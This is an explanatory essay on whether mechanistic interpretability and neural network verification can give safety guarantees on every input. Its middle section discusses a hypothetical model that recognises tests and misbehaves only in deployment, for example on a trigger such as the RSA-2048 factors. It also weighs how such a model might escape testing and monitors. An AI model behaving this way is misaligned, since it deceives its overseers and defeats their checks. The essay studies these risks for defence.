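# Whether mechanistic understanding of a model can support safety guarantees on all inputs

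## What a guarantee on all inputs says

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation. An automatic training process, not a programmer, sets its constants, called weights, and nobody can tell just by reading them why the network gives the answers it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

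A guarantee on all inputs is a proved statement that some property holds for every input in a stated set. Researchers mostly test their explanations on average, over a sample of typical inputs, which is a weaker standard. Whether explanations can support a guarantee on all inputs depends a good deal on what one wants to guarantee.

### Four claims about a model

We can treat the model as a function M that takes an input x from a set X, the input domain, and returns an output M(x). For an image classifier, the output is a label. For a language model, it is a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) splits it into an input specification, which defines a region of inputs, and an output specification, which states the property that every resulting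 output must have.

| Claim | In symbols | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | for all x in X: M(x) is acceptable for x | one bad input anywhere in X |
| Average case | E[f(x, M(x))] ≥ b, over x from D | a mean score below b |
| Tail bound | Pr[e(x) ≤ t] ≥ p, over x from D | bad inputs that make up more than 1 − p of D |
| Local robustness | for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: M(x) = M(x₀) | one changed output near x₀ |

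Here D is a probability distribution over inputs, f is a score such as accuracy, and e(x) measures the error in the output at x. The input x₀ is one chosen input, and ε is a small distance from it.

A small example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A controller takes a temperature, a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and returns a valve setting. The correct setting is 0 for temperatures up to 500 and 10 for higher ones, and the specification allows an error of at most 1. Suppose the controller is exactly right except from 701 to 720, where it returns 0, and all temperatures are equally likely. The mean error is 0.2, so the claim "the mean error is at most 0.5" is true. The claim "at least 99% of inputs stay within the limit" is false, since only 98% do. If an engineer corrects the output for fifteen of the twenty temperatures, 99.5% of inputs stay within the limit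 and the second claim becomes true, but the claim that every input does is still false.

The local claim holds around 200 both before and after the repair, because every temperature from 150 to 250 gives the setting 0. Before the repair it also held around 710, with ε equal to 9, because the controller returned the same wrong setting for every neighbour. Local robustness shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is right. It is still a common target of formal work on networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) states the robustness problem as deciding whether every input in a small neighbourhood of a fixed input has the same class label as that input.

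An average-case claim can also be a theorem. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a model's expected score, and calls this performance global because the expectation is taken over the whole input distribution. But a proof that accuracy is at least 95% still allows the model to fail on one input in twenty, and does not identify which ones. A bound on average accuracy guarantees correctness on every input only if the bound is exactly 100% and every input has nonzero probability.

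Some researchers defend tail bounds because they think the worst case is the wrong target. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that practical networks are unlikely to satisfy the worst-case definition of robustness, and proposes that a network should instead be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over its input distribution. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues train networks to withstand most small changes to an input instead of all of them, and report better trade-offs between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

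A method for proving any of these claims must first be sound. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls a solver sound if the property holds whenever the solver returns "holds". A sound solver may still return "unknown" for a true property, unless it is also complete, which means that it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when there is a real violation. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example of a violation. For the function f(x) = x, with inputs within 0.1 of 1, the claim that the output is at least 1 fails at x = 0.99. A sound conclusion can still be uninformative. "Accuracy is at least 0%" is true of any model, and Gross and colleagues call such a bound vacuous.

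### Counting the prompts

When a model has few enough possible inputs, a guarantee on all of them can be established by running the model on each one. Gross and colleagues study toy models that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough for a computer to test them all.

Language models have too many possible inputs to test them all. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) introduced GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 of them at a time (*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 2025). That allows 50,257²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, prompts of just 20 tokens, and about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts of the full 1,024. A machine that ran a billion billion prompts every second would need about 10⁷⁶ seconds to get through the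 20-token prompts, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

So enumeration cannot settle the claim about every prompt or compute an exact mean or tail over the whole domain. It is feasible only for the smallest local claims. A 20-token prompt has about a million neighbours that differ from it in one token, which is few enough to check, but about 480 billion that differ in two.

Sampling works much better for averages and tails, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the domain. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates how many random inputs are needed to put an upper limit on a given percentile of some error. For the 99th percentile, 1,736 samples give a limit that is correct with 99% probability. For the 99.9th percentile, 31,236 samples give one that is correct with 99.9% probability. These experiments take little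 compute, but they do not cover every input. If 99.9% of all 20-token prompts are fine, there may still be 10⁹¹ that are not. Nearly all of those would be gibberish that no ordinary user would type, though an attacker might.

A guarantee on all inputs requires reasoning about the function the model computes. Neural network verification does this by propagating whole sets of inputs through the network at once. Mechanistic interpretability offers another basis for this reasoning, an explanation of what the weights do.

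### What an explanation consists of

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the descriptions are correct. For a language model, the obvious parts are those of the transformer, the design GPT-2 uses.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's layers as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream, which does no processing itself. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which starts a running total for that token's position. Each layer reads from this total and adds its own result. After the last layer, the model converts the total into scores, called logits, for the possible next tokens. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron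 (MLP) then processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

A circuit is a subset of these components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the proposed algorithm, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

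To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing each excluded component's output with some other value, and check whether the behaviour remains. The result is a second function, C(x), that can be compared with M(x). C depends on the replacement value as well as the circuit. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation, which inserts 0, gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier one's average output. They instead used mean ablation, inserting each component's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use resample ablation, which inserts whatever the component produces on some other input.

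Heads and neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions or units in the network's internal activity that they can interpret as representing a concept. They find features by training a second, more interpretable network to imitate part of the first. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the activity at one point in the model while keeping only a few of its many units active at once. A transcoder learns to produce the output of one step of the computation, such as an MLP, from that step's input. Either can serve as a replacement network, run in place of the original part.

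Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are imperfect imitations of what they replace. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units into GPT-4, and the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a transcoder that spans layers. The replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident, but this level of agreement is still far too low to treat the two models as equivalent.

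### Faithful to what, and on which inputs

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, run as a computation, matches what the model does. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, follow common practice in scoring a circuit as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the average margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong one's, G is the full model, and ∅ is the baseline with the circuit's components ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's average margin. It does not mean that the two agree on each prompt: a circuit whose margin is too large on half the prompts and too small on the rest can score 1 as well. The score is also sensitive to method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that reasonable-looking variations in the procedure often change it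 significantly, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) that it can rank a worse circuit above a better one of the same size.

"Matches" is also ambiguous. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation also follows the model's internal steps. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) using Fourier transforms. An explanation in which the transformer adds digits and carries could give every output correctly but get all the internal steps wrong. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) warn in *Causal Abstraction* against such "just-so" stories, which have no connection to the model's inner workings.

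An explanation that matched the model's outputs on every input would be enough for a guarantee about those outputs. But as already explained, there are too many prompts to check one by one. A proof has to argue from the model's internal steps, so a false account of those steps is of little use.

Any claim of faithfulness also has an input domain, even if unstated. Wang and colleagues average over sentences generated from 15 templates. Rai and colleagues point out that in circuit research a task has no formal definition beyond the dataset that represents it, and they tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They wrote variants of four standard tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that carried over in both directions, 86 in one direction only, and 7 in neither.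 In a task that asks which object is in which box, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Each of the four claims can apply to the gap between C and M as well as to M alone. Wang and colleagues make an average-case claim, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examine high percentiles of the gap, which a tail bound would constrain. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to their replacement network so that it reproduces the original's outputs exactly, but the corrections are specific to one prompt, so the exact match covers only that input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states faithfulness as a universal claim: ‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in a union of small regions around chosen inputs. Under this bound, if C stays inside a safety limit by more than δ throughout that union,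 then M stays inside the limit there too.

### Describing, proving and convincing

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso write that if circuits are ever to serve for guarantees, "it is crucial to describe the neural network's behavior on all inputs". This seems to ask for both too much and too little. A complete description already exists, in the form of the weights. As Geiger and colleagues observe, there is an obvious sense in which all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model are already known. Those facts fix the output on every input, and they do not make it any easier to see whether a forbidden output ever occurs.

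But proving one property on every input can take very little understanding. If an engineer adds a last step to the valve controller that cuts any setting above 10 down to 10, a one-line proof shows that the setting never exceeds 10, whatever the rest of the network computes. The proof doesn't explain how the controller picks a setting.

An explanation that people find convincing also differs from a guarantee on all inputs. The three-step account of Mary and John is easy to follow, and experiments support it on average over its templates, but it could still be wrong about some rare sentence.

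A convincing explanation might lead to a proof if we assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. Gross and colleagues do this with a method they call pessimal ablation. They set the unexplained parts of the model to the values that most damage its performance, and prove the bound under that assumption. A partial explanation can then support a guarantee, provided the unexplained parts are small enough that their worst case does not make the bound too weak to be useful.

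## Why behaviour on typical inputs may not be enough

Proofs of this kind take far more work than tests, and engineers check most software by testing it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, have argued that testing will not be enough for some models. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some failures are unacceptable even once.
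2. The inputs a model receives in use differ from the inputs in its tests, because attackers choose some of them, optimisation selects others, and circumstances change.
3. A capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in use.
4. Evidence about typical inputs therefore does not bound the failures that matter.

Premise 1 is a problem by itself, because rare failures are hard to rule out even when use exactly resembles testing. Under the other two premises, use also differs from testing.

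### Failures that matter even once

Whether a single failure matters depends on what the model can affect. In *Low stakes alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Film recommendation is an example. If a model's recommendations get worse, the developers can notice and retrain it, so an average-case claim is enough. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with high-stakes settings, where catastrophic outcomes are possible and the aim is to avoid the worst failures. Running a bank's payments is high-stakes because a million correct payments would not make up for sending the whole balance to a thief once.

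So the premise is true of only some deployments, and a developer can sometimes make it false by restricting what the model can do.

Even in high-stakes settings, a model does not need to be right about everything. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's notion of "acceptable" behaviour. We should be content with any model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour on every input should not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. Developers would then want evidence that the model performs well on average, and a guarantee that it never takes any of a much smaller set of forbidden actions on any input.

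How the model fails also matters. If it produces garbled output on an unfamiliar input, that output serves no purpose, except perhaps an attacker's. A model that keeps all its skill but pursues a goal nobody intended will tend to do harm systematically. Ruling out every garbled answer is probably hopeless, and the case for a guarantee on all inputs is strongest when the guarantee is against skilled pursuit of the wrong goal.

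### What a clean test record shows

Suppose for now that premises 2 and 3 are false, so that every input in use comes independently from the same distribution as the tests. Let p be the probability that a random input causes an unacceptable failure. The probability that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

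(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 59 tests, the bound on the failure rate is about 5%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate the same sample size for the 95th percentile of an error.

A million tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may well be zero, but the tests can't rule out a rate that high. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion uses takes 3 billion tests without a failure. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses would be 63%.

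Hubinger reaches a similar result by a different method. He starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. After n clean tests, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). For a million tests and a billion uses, that is 99.9%. To reduce it to 1%, developers would need about 99 times as many tests as uses.

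The uniform prior is pessimistic because it assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Someone with good reason to think the rate might be zero would get a much lower figure. But that reason would have to come from something other than the tests, such as an account of how the model works.

Aerospace engineers met this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, starts from the traditional requirement of a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours, which applies to systems such as aircraft controls. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

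One shortcut is to fix each bug as it turns up and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli try this on data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. For a system that takes ten inputs a second, the target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours means 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

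Butler and Finelli do find an exception. If a system takes only one input a month, and engineers can test it at ten inputs a second, they need just 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because real-time systems are rarely so slow, but it may apply to some AI systems. A model that makes one irreversible decision a month could be tested on a lifetime's worth of decisions in an afternoon. Somebody would have to judge each answer, though, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program. The test decisions would also have to resemble the real ones.

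### Inputs nobody sampled

We can quantify how closely use resembles testing. Suppose no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in testing. Then the failure rate in use is at most k times the failure rate in testing, and n tests without a failure bound the rate in use at 3k/n. With a million tests and k equal to 10, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which may be acceptable. With k equal to a million, the bound is 3, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

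For an attacker, k has no useful limit. The partly repaired valve controller still failed at 5 temperatures out of 1,000, so someone who knows those temperatures and can set them can make it fail every time. The gap between the average failure rate and the attacker's is far wider for language models, because an attacker may need only one 20-token prompt out of 10⁹⁴ possible ones.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that machine-learning systems are exploitable by default. It also argues that research on adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to such attacks, had made only modest progress despite significant attention. This assessment was based on the systems of 2023 and doesn't show that the problem is permanent.

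Training can find inputs on which a model fails, even without a human attacker. Developers often train one model against the scores of another, called a reward model. The training process then searches for outputs that score well, including some that do so only because the reward model is wrong about them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give an example in which researchers edit a reward model to fit human values better, and the model in training then finds conditions under which the edits fail. They acknowledge that this is speculation until somebody builds safety measures on circuits. The FAR.AI document extends the worry to most alignment schemes, since they depend on a helper model to train or check the main one.

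Circumstances can also change without anyone searching for a weakness. A model may receive news from after its training, or a customer may connect it to a tool that didn't exist when its developers wrote the tests. In these cases k may be moderate for most inputs, but nobody can measure it before the changes happen.

Developers usually respond by attacking the model before deployment and training it on the inputs that made it fail. This is much better than random sampling, but a failed search shows only that this particular adversary found nothing. If each further failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, a search a thousand times longer finds only about ten more failures. After deployment, other people may well search for longer than the developers did.

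A worst-case guarantee avoids this difficulty because it requires no assumption about where inputs come from. In *Introduction*, a textbook chapter on the analysis of algorithms, Roughgarden calls strong worst-case guarantees the "holy grail" of algorithm design because they certify good performance whatever the application. He adds that such guarantees are impossible for many fundamental problems.

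### A model that recognises its tests

Besides failing on rare or unfamiliar inputs, a model might fail on exactly those inputs that it does not recognise as tests. Hubinger considers a model that appears aligned during training but pursues some other goal in deployment. To do this, it looks for signs of which situation it is in, such as the date.

Hubinger takes a more extreme example from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes, published as a factoring challenge, and nobody had published its factors when Hubinger wrote. If a model misbehaved only when its input contained those factors, its developers could not write a test that exposed the misbehaviour without first factoring the number. The model would only need to multiply two numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048. The misbehaviour could begin once someone published the factors. The same problem arises with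 any condition that is easier to check than to produce.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on recognition. Suppose a model's goal is to misbehave at least once in use, and the developers discard it if it misbehaves in any test. If it can't distinguish the two, all it can do is misbehave at random at some fixed rate. With n tests and m uses, and the best possible choice of rate, the chance that it passes every test and then misbehaves in use is

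(n/(n + m))^(n/m) × m/(n + m)

If a model cannot distinguish tests from real uses, its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving in use is at most 25% when there are as many uses as tests, and at most about 0.4% when there are a hundred times as many tests as uses. Under that condition, testing can work even against an adversarial model. But a model that recognises every test can pass them all and still misbehave in use, however many tests there are.

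A model that relied on recognising tests would risk being caught if its recognition were imperfect. If it mistook one test in a thousand for real use, and misbehaved each time, it would almost certainly be caught within ten thousand tests. It would be less likely to be caught if it waited for a signal that no test contains, as in the RSA-2048 example. This thought experiment shows that no number of clean tests could rule out such a model, but it does not show that training produces one. How reliably a given model recognises tests, and whether its behaviour changes when it does, are empirical questions.

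Christiano's proposed remedy is to let the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. For example, the adversary might propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer would then estimate how the model would behave on an input that fits the description. Nobody can run the model on a description, so the overseer has to reason from the model's internals. Hubinger expects success to depend heavily on how good the tools for inspecting those internals are, and on whether the model can deceive them.

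The Alignment Research Center (ARC) distrusts samples even more. Its rules for analysing a model forbid even inferring a low average loss from a low loss on 100 random inputs.

### What this asks of an explanation

An explanation tested only on typical inputs has the same weakness. A researcher can check the statement "neuron 10 in layer 8 detects cats" by studying one neuron, but checking "no neuron in this model detects cats" requires accounting for all of them. Alignment researchers call the ability to answer questions about a chosen part of a model best-case transparency, and the ability to answer questions about everything in the model worst-case transparency.

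Most safety questions require a comprehensive understanding of the model. Researchers learn something important if they find a component that detects tests, but they learn little if they find no such detector among the twenty components most active on ordinary prompts, because it might stay inactive until the right input arrives. A similar worry motivates uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's demand for a description of behaviour on all inputs.

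Developers can make the problem worse by penalising a model whenever their tools detect deception. This training may remove the deception, or it may remove only what the tools can detect. A model that could work out how the tools operate would be even harder to inspect.

A more hopeful argument is that training improves only the parts of a network that affect its outputs on training inputs. Parts that never run on those inputs have had no chance to become skilled at anything, so competent misbehaviour would have to reuse parts that do run on ordinary inputs. If so, researchers who fully understood a model's ordinary behaviour would already have seen most of what it needs to misbehave competently, though they might still miss the condition that triggers the misbehaviour. The argument relies on an unproven view of how training works, and it doesn't rule out nonsensical outputs.

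### Aircraft fly without such proofs

Aircraft carry passengers even though nobody has proved that their software is correct on every input. Certification relies on tests, redundancy and a disciplined process as well as proof, so it may seem odd to hold a language model to a higher standard than an autopilot.

Redundancy works for hardware because processors with separate power supplies and enough shielding can reasonably be assumed to fail independently, so engineers can multiply small probabilities to get tiny ones. Butler and Finelli examine the software equivalent, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, the system then has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in a given hour. Without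 independence, that chance could be anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻².

Programmers seem to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also can't show that a better set of versions is as independent as required. If the versions fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred-year test would probably not reveal a joint failure.

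The objection is still right about what engineers do. Butler and Finelli themselves expected engineers to use redundant software in life-critical systems because of its intuitive merits, even though no experiment could show that it was reliable enough. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. People accept machines that can kill on weaker evidence than a proof, including a judgement about how other people built them.

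That judgement is harder to make about a neural network. Programmers write an autopilot's code to meet a specification, and reviewers can read the code. Nobody can review a network's weights in that way, and even good records of its training don't reveal which computation the network learned. People may also search for inputs that make a network fail, whereas the weather an autopilot faces isn't chosen to bring the aircraft down.

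AI developers can have evidence of safety that falls short of a proof. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists five sources of trust in an AI agent: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues ask developers for a structured argument that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is weaker than a proof that they cannot. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes several problems with relying on tested behaviour, including adversarial dynamics and limits on data, but still stresses how powerful a serious science of AI behaviour could be, especially if AI systems do much of the work.

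### Narrow properties and layered defences

A second objection is that a guarantee on all inputs may concern a very narrow property, such as "never sends more than £10,000 without a signature". This seems correct. As with the limit on the valve setting, the proof does not require a complete explanation of the model, though the property must still hold for every input.

The hard part is then writing the specification. "Never deceives the user" is harder to specify than a payment limit, and a proof of a simpler property that only resembles it would be less useful. One proposal is to use a slow but trusted model as the specification for a faster one. The guarantee would then be only as good as the trusted model, and anyone proving it would have to work with a specification as complicated as the faster model.

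The other possibility is to accept that the model is fallible and put defences around it. Suppose the model attempts something forbidden once in 10,000 uses, and a monitor misses one forbidden action in 10,000. If these failures are independent, a forbidden action gets through once in 100 million uses. If they are perfectly correlated, it gets through once in 10,000, and the monitor adds nothing. A monitor trained on similar data to the model may well fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli found the same problem of shared failures with three versions of a program, but here it is harder because an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both the model and the monitor.

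Layers help most when they differ in kind. A small program that blocks payments above a limit can be simple enough to prove correct, and then the limit holds however the model in front of it fails. Layers also help when a catastrophe requires several failures instead of one. Hubinger estimates that developers who can survive a single unacceptable action get a significantly better guarantee from the same number of tests, as long as deployment still resembles testing. The FAR.AI document describes fault-tolerant alignment, which would let alignment schemes work even when models are vulnerable, as neglected and plausibly tractable.

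### The argument that remains

These objections show that not every model needs a guarantee on all inputs, and that a guarantee doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. A film recommender needs neither. Even a high-stakes model may not need a guarantee if a simple, proven barrier prevents it from causing anything irreversible.

No number of clean tests on typical inputs can bound the risk from a model if a single failure could be catastrophic, no outside barrier would prevent the harm, and attackers, optimisation or the model's own recognition of tests can make it behave differently in use. The developers of such a model need a reason to believe that it will never take one particular kind of action on any input that could reach it, and that reason has to come from how the model computes its outputs. For a large network, it may be impossible to find such a reason.

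## Verifying a network from its weights alone

Neural network verification is one way to seek a safety guarantee without understanding the model. It calculates limits on the outputs directly from the weights, and these limits hold whatever the neurons represent. Given a network and a specification, a verification tool must either prove that no permitted input leads to an unsafe output or find a counterexample, a permitted input that does.

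### Intervals

The simplest way to prove such a limit uses intervals. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1, and we want limits on f(x) = x − x. Interval arithmetic has a rule for each operation. For subtraction, the lower limit is the smallest first number minus the largest second number, and the upper limit is the largest first number minus the smallest second number. Here that gives

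[0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]

although the true value is always 0.

The answer is sound, because 0 lies between −1 and 1, but loose, because the rule treats the two terms as unrelated numbers. We can tighten it by cutting [0, 1] into smaller pieces, but this is slow, since even a thousand equal pieces only show that the result is within 0.001 of 0. Noticing that the two terms are the same number gives exactly 0 in one step. This is a simple example of how knowing the structure of a calculation can shorten a proof about it. People who want to base guarantees on mechanistic interpretability hope for the same effect on a much larger scale.

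Most of the networks that researchers verify consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two of them are enough to build a limiter, which keeps a signal between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂

When x is negative, both units output 0. When x is between 0 and 1, only the first is active, and y = x. When x is above 1, both are active, and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 3, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.

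Interval propagation bounds each step of the network in turn. The first unit's output lies in [0, 3]. The second unit's input lies in [−2, 2], so its output lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting the second output interval from the first puts y in [−2, 3]. This bound is sound, but it does not prove the property, because the intervals do not preserve the fact that both units receive the same x. For y to reach 3, x would have to be 3 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second.

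These errors compound with depth. If each layer tripled the width of the intervals, twelve layers would widen them by a factor of about 530,000. The final bounds for a large network are therefore likely to be too wide to guarantee anything.

### Straight lines and cases

Linear relaxation loses less, because it records how each unit depends on the input. A ReLU is not a straight line, but we can trap it between two. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

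αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the first unit of the limiter, l = −1 and u = 3, so h₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 1). For the second, h₂ ≥ α(x − 1). Subtracting gives

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − α(x − 1)

If we choose α = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and y ≤ 1.5 for every x in the range. Other slopes give looser upper limits, such as 3 for a slope of 0 and 2 for a slope of 1. The corresponding calculation for the lower limit gives −0.5. Good tools search for the best slopes automatically, using the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains a network.

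A limit of 1.5 still does not prove the property. Branch-and-bound gets the rest of the way by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. In the limiter we can split on whether the first unit is active:

- If x is negative, both units output 0, so y = 0.
- If x is 0 or more, the first unit outputs exactly x. The lower line with α = 1 gives h₂ ≥ x − 1, so y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1.

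Every x falls under one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.

| Method | Limits on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 to 3 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 0 to 1 |
| True range | 0 to 1 |

If a case remains undecided, the tool splits it again, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into 20 pieces gives 20 cases for one input and 3.2 million for five. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, the number of cases has almost 4,000 digits. Tools for larger networks therefore tend to split on whether a unit is active, as we just did. With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ cases, which for 300 units is about 10⁹⁰. In practice the number is often far smaller, because many units stay active or inactive throughout the region and a single bound can settle a group of cases.

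The difficulty of the proof depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. A tool called ReluSplitter converts a network into another that computes exactly the same function but has more units that switch on and off within the region, which makes the same property harder to prove. Someone who knew how the second network was made could undo the change and prove the property on the original.

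### What the tools can prove

Since 2020, the developers of these tools have compared them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The rules allow about six hours for each set of problems, and all the tools run on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound, came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

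α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the sets show what kinds of network and property are within reach.

| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Time per problem | Result |
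|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | correct advice over ranges of five inputs | 116 s | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | two safety conditions over the whole bounded state space | about 90 s on average | 6 proved, 6 refuted, of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same label near a given image | 100 s | 127 proved, 33 refuted, of 200 |
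| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | same label after small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 20 min on average | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label near a given image | 100 s | at least 117 proved, of 200 |

When researchers first attempted the collision-avoidance problems, some took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 of them, each in less than two minutes. Much of this improvement seems to come from splitting problems into cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties in this set.

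The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how many inputs a proof covers. VGG16 is larger than GPT-2 small, but each VGG16 result covers only the neighbourhood of a single image. A CIFAR image is smaller, with 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can move by one step either way, a proof for that region covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images, so the proof covers roughly one in 10⁵⁹³². Proofs around every image in a large test set would still leave out nearly all possible images.

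Most of the problems in the competition are local in this way. The controller certificates are an exception, because their property must hold at every state the controlled system can be in, within fixed limits. This guarantee covers all inputs within those limits, and it is possible partly because the networks have between two and six input variables.

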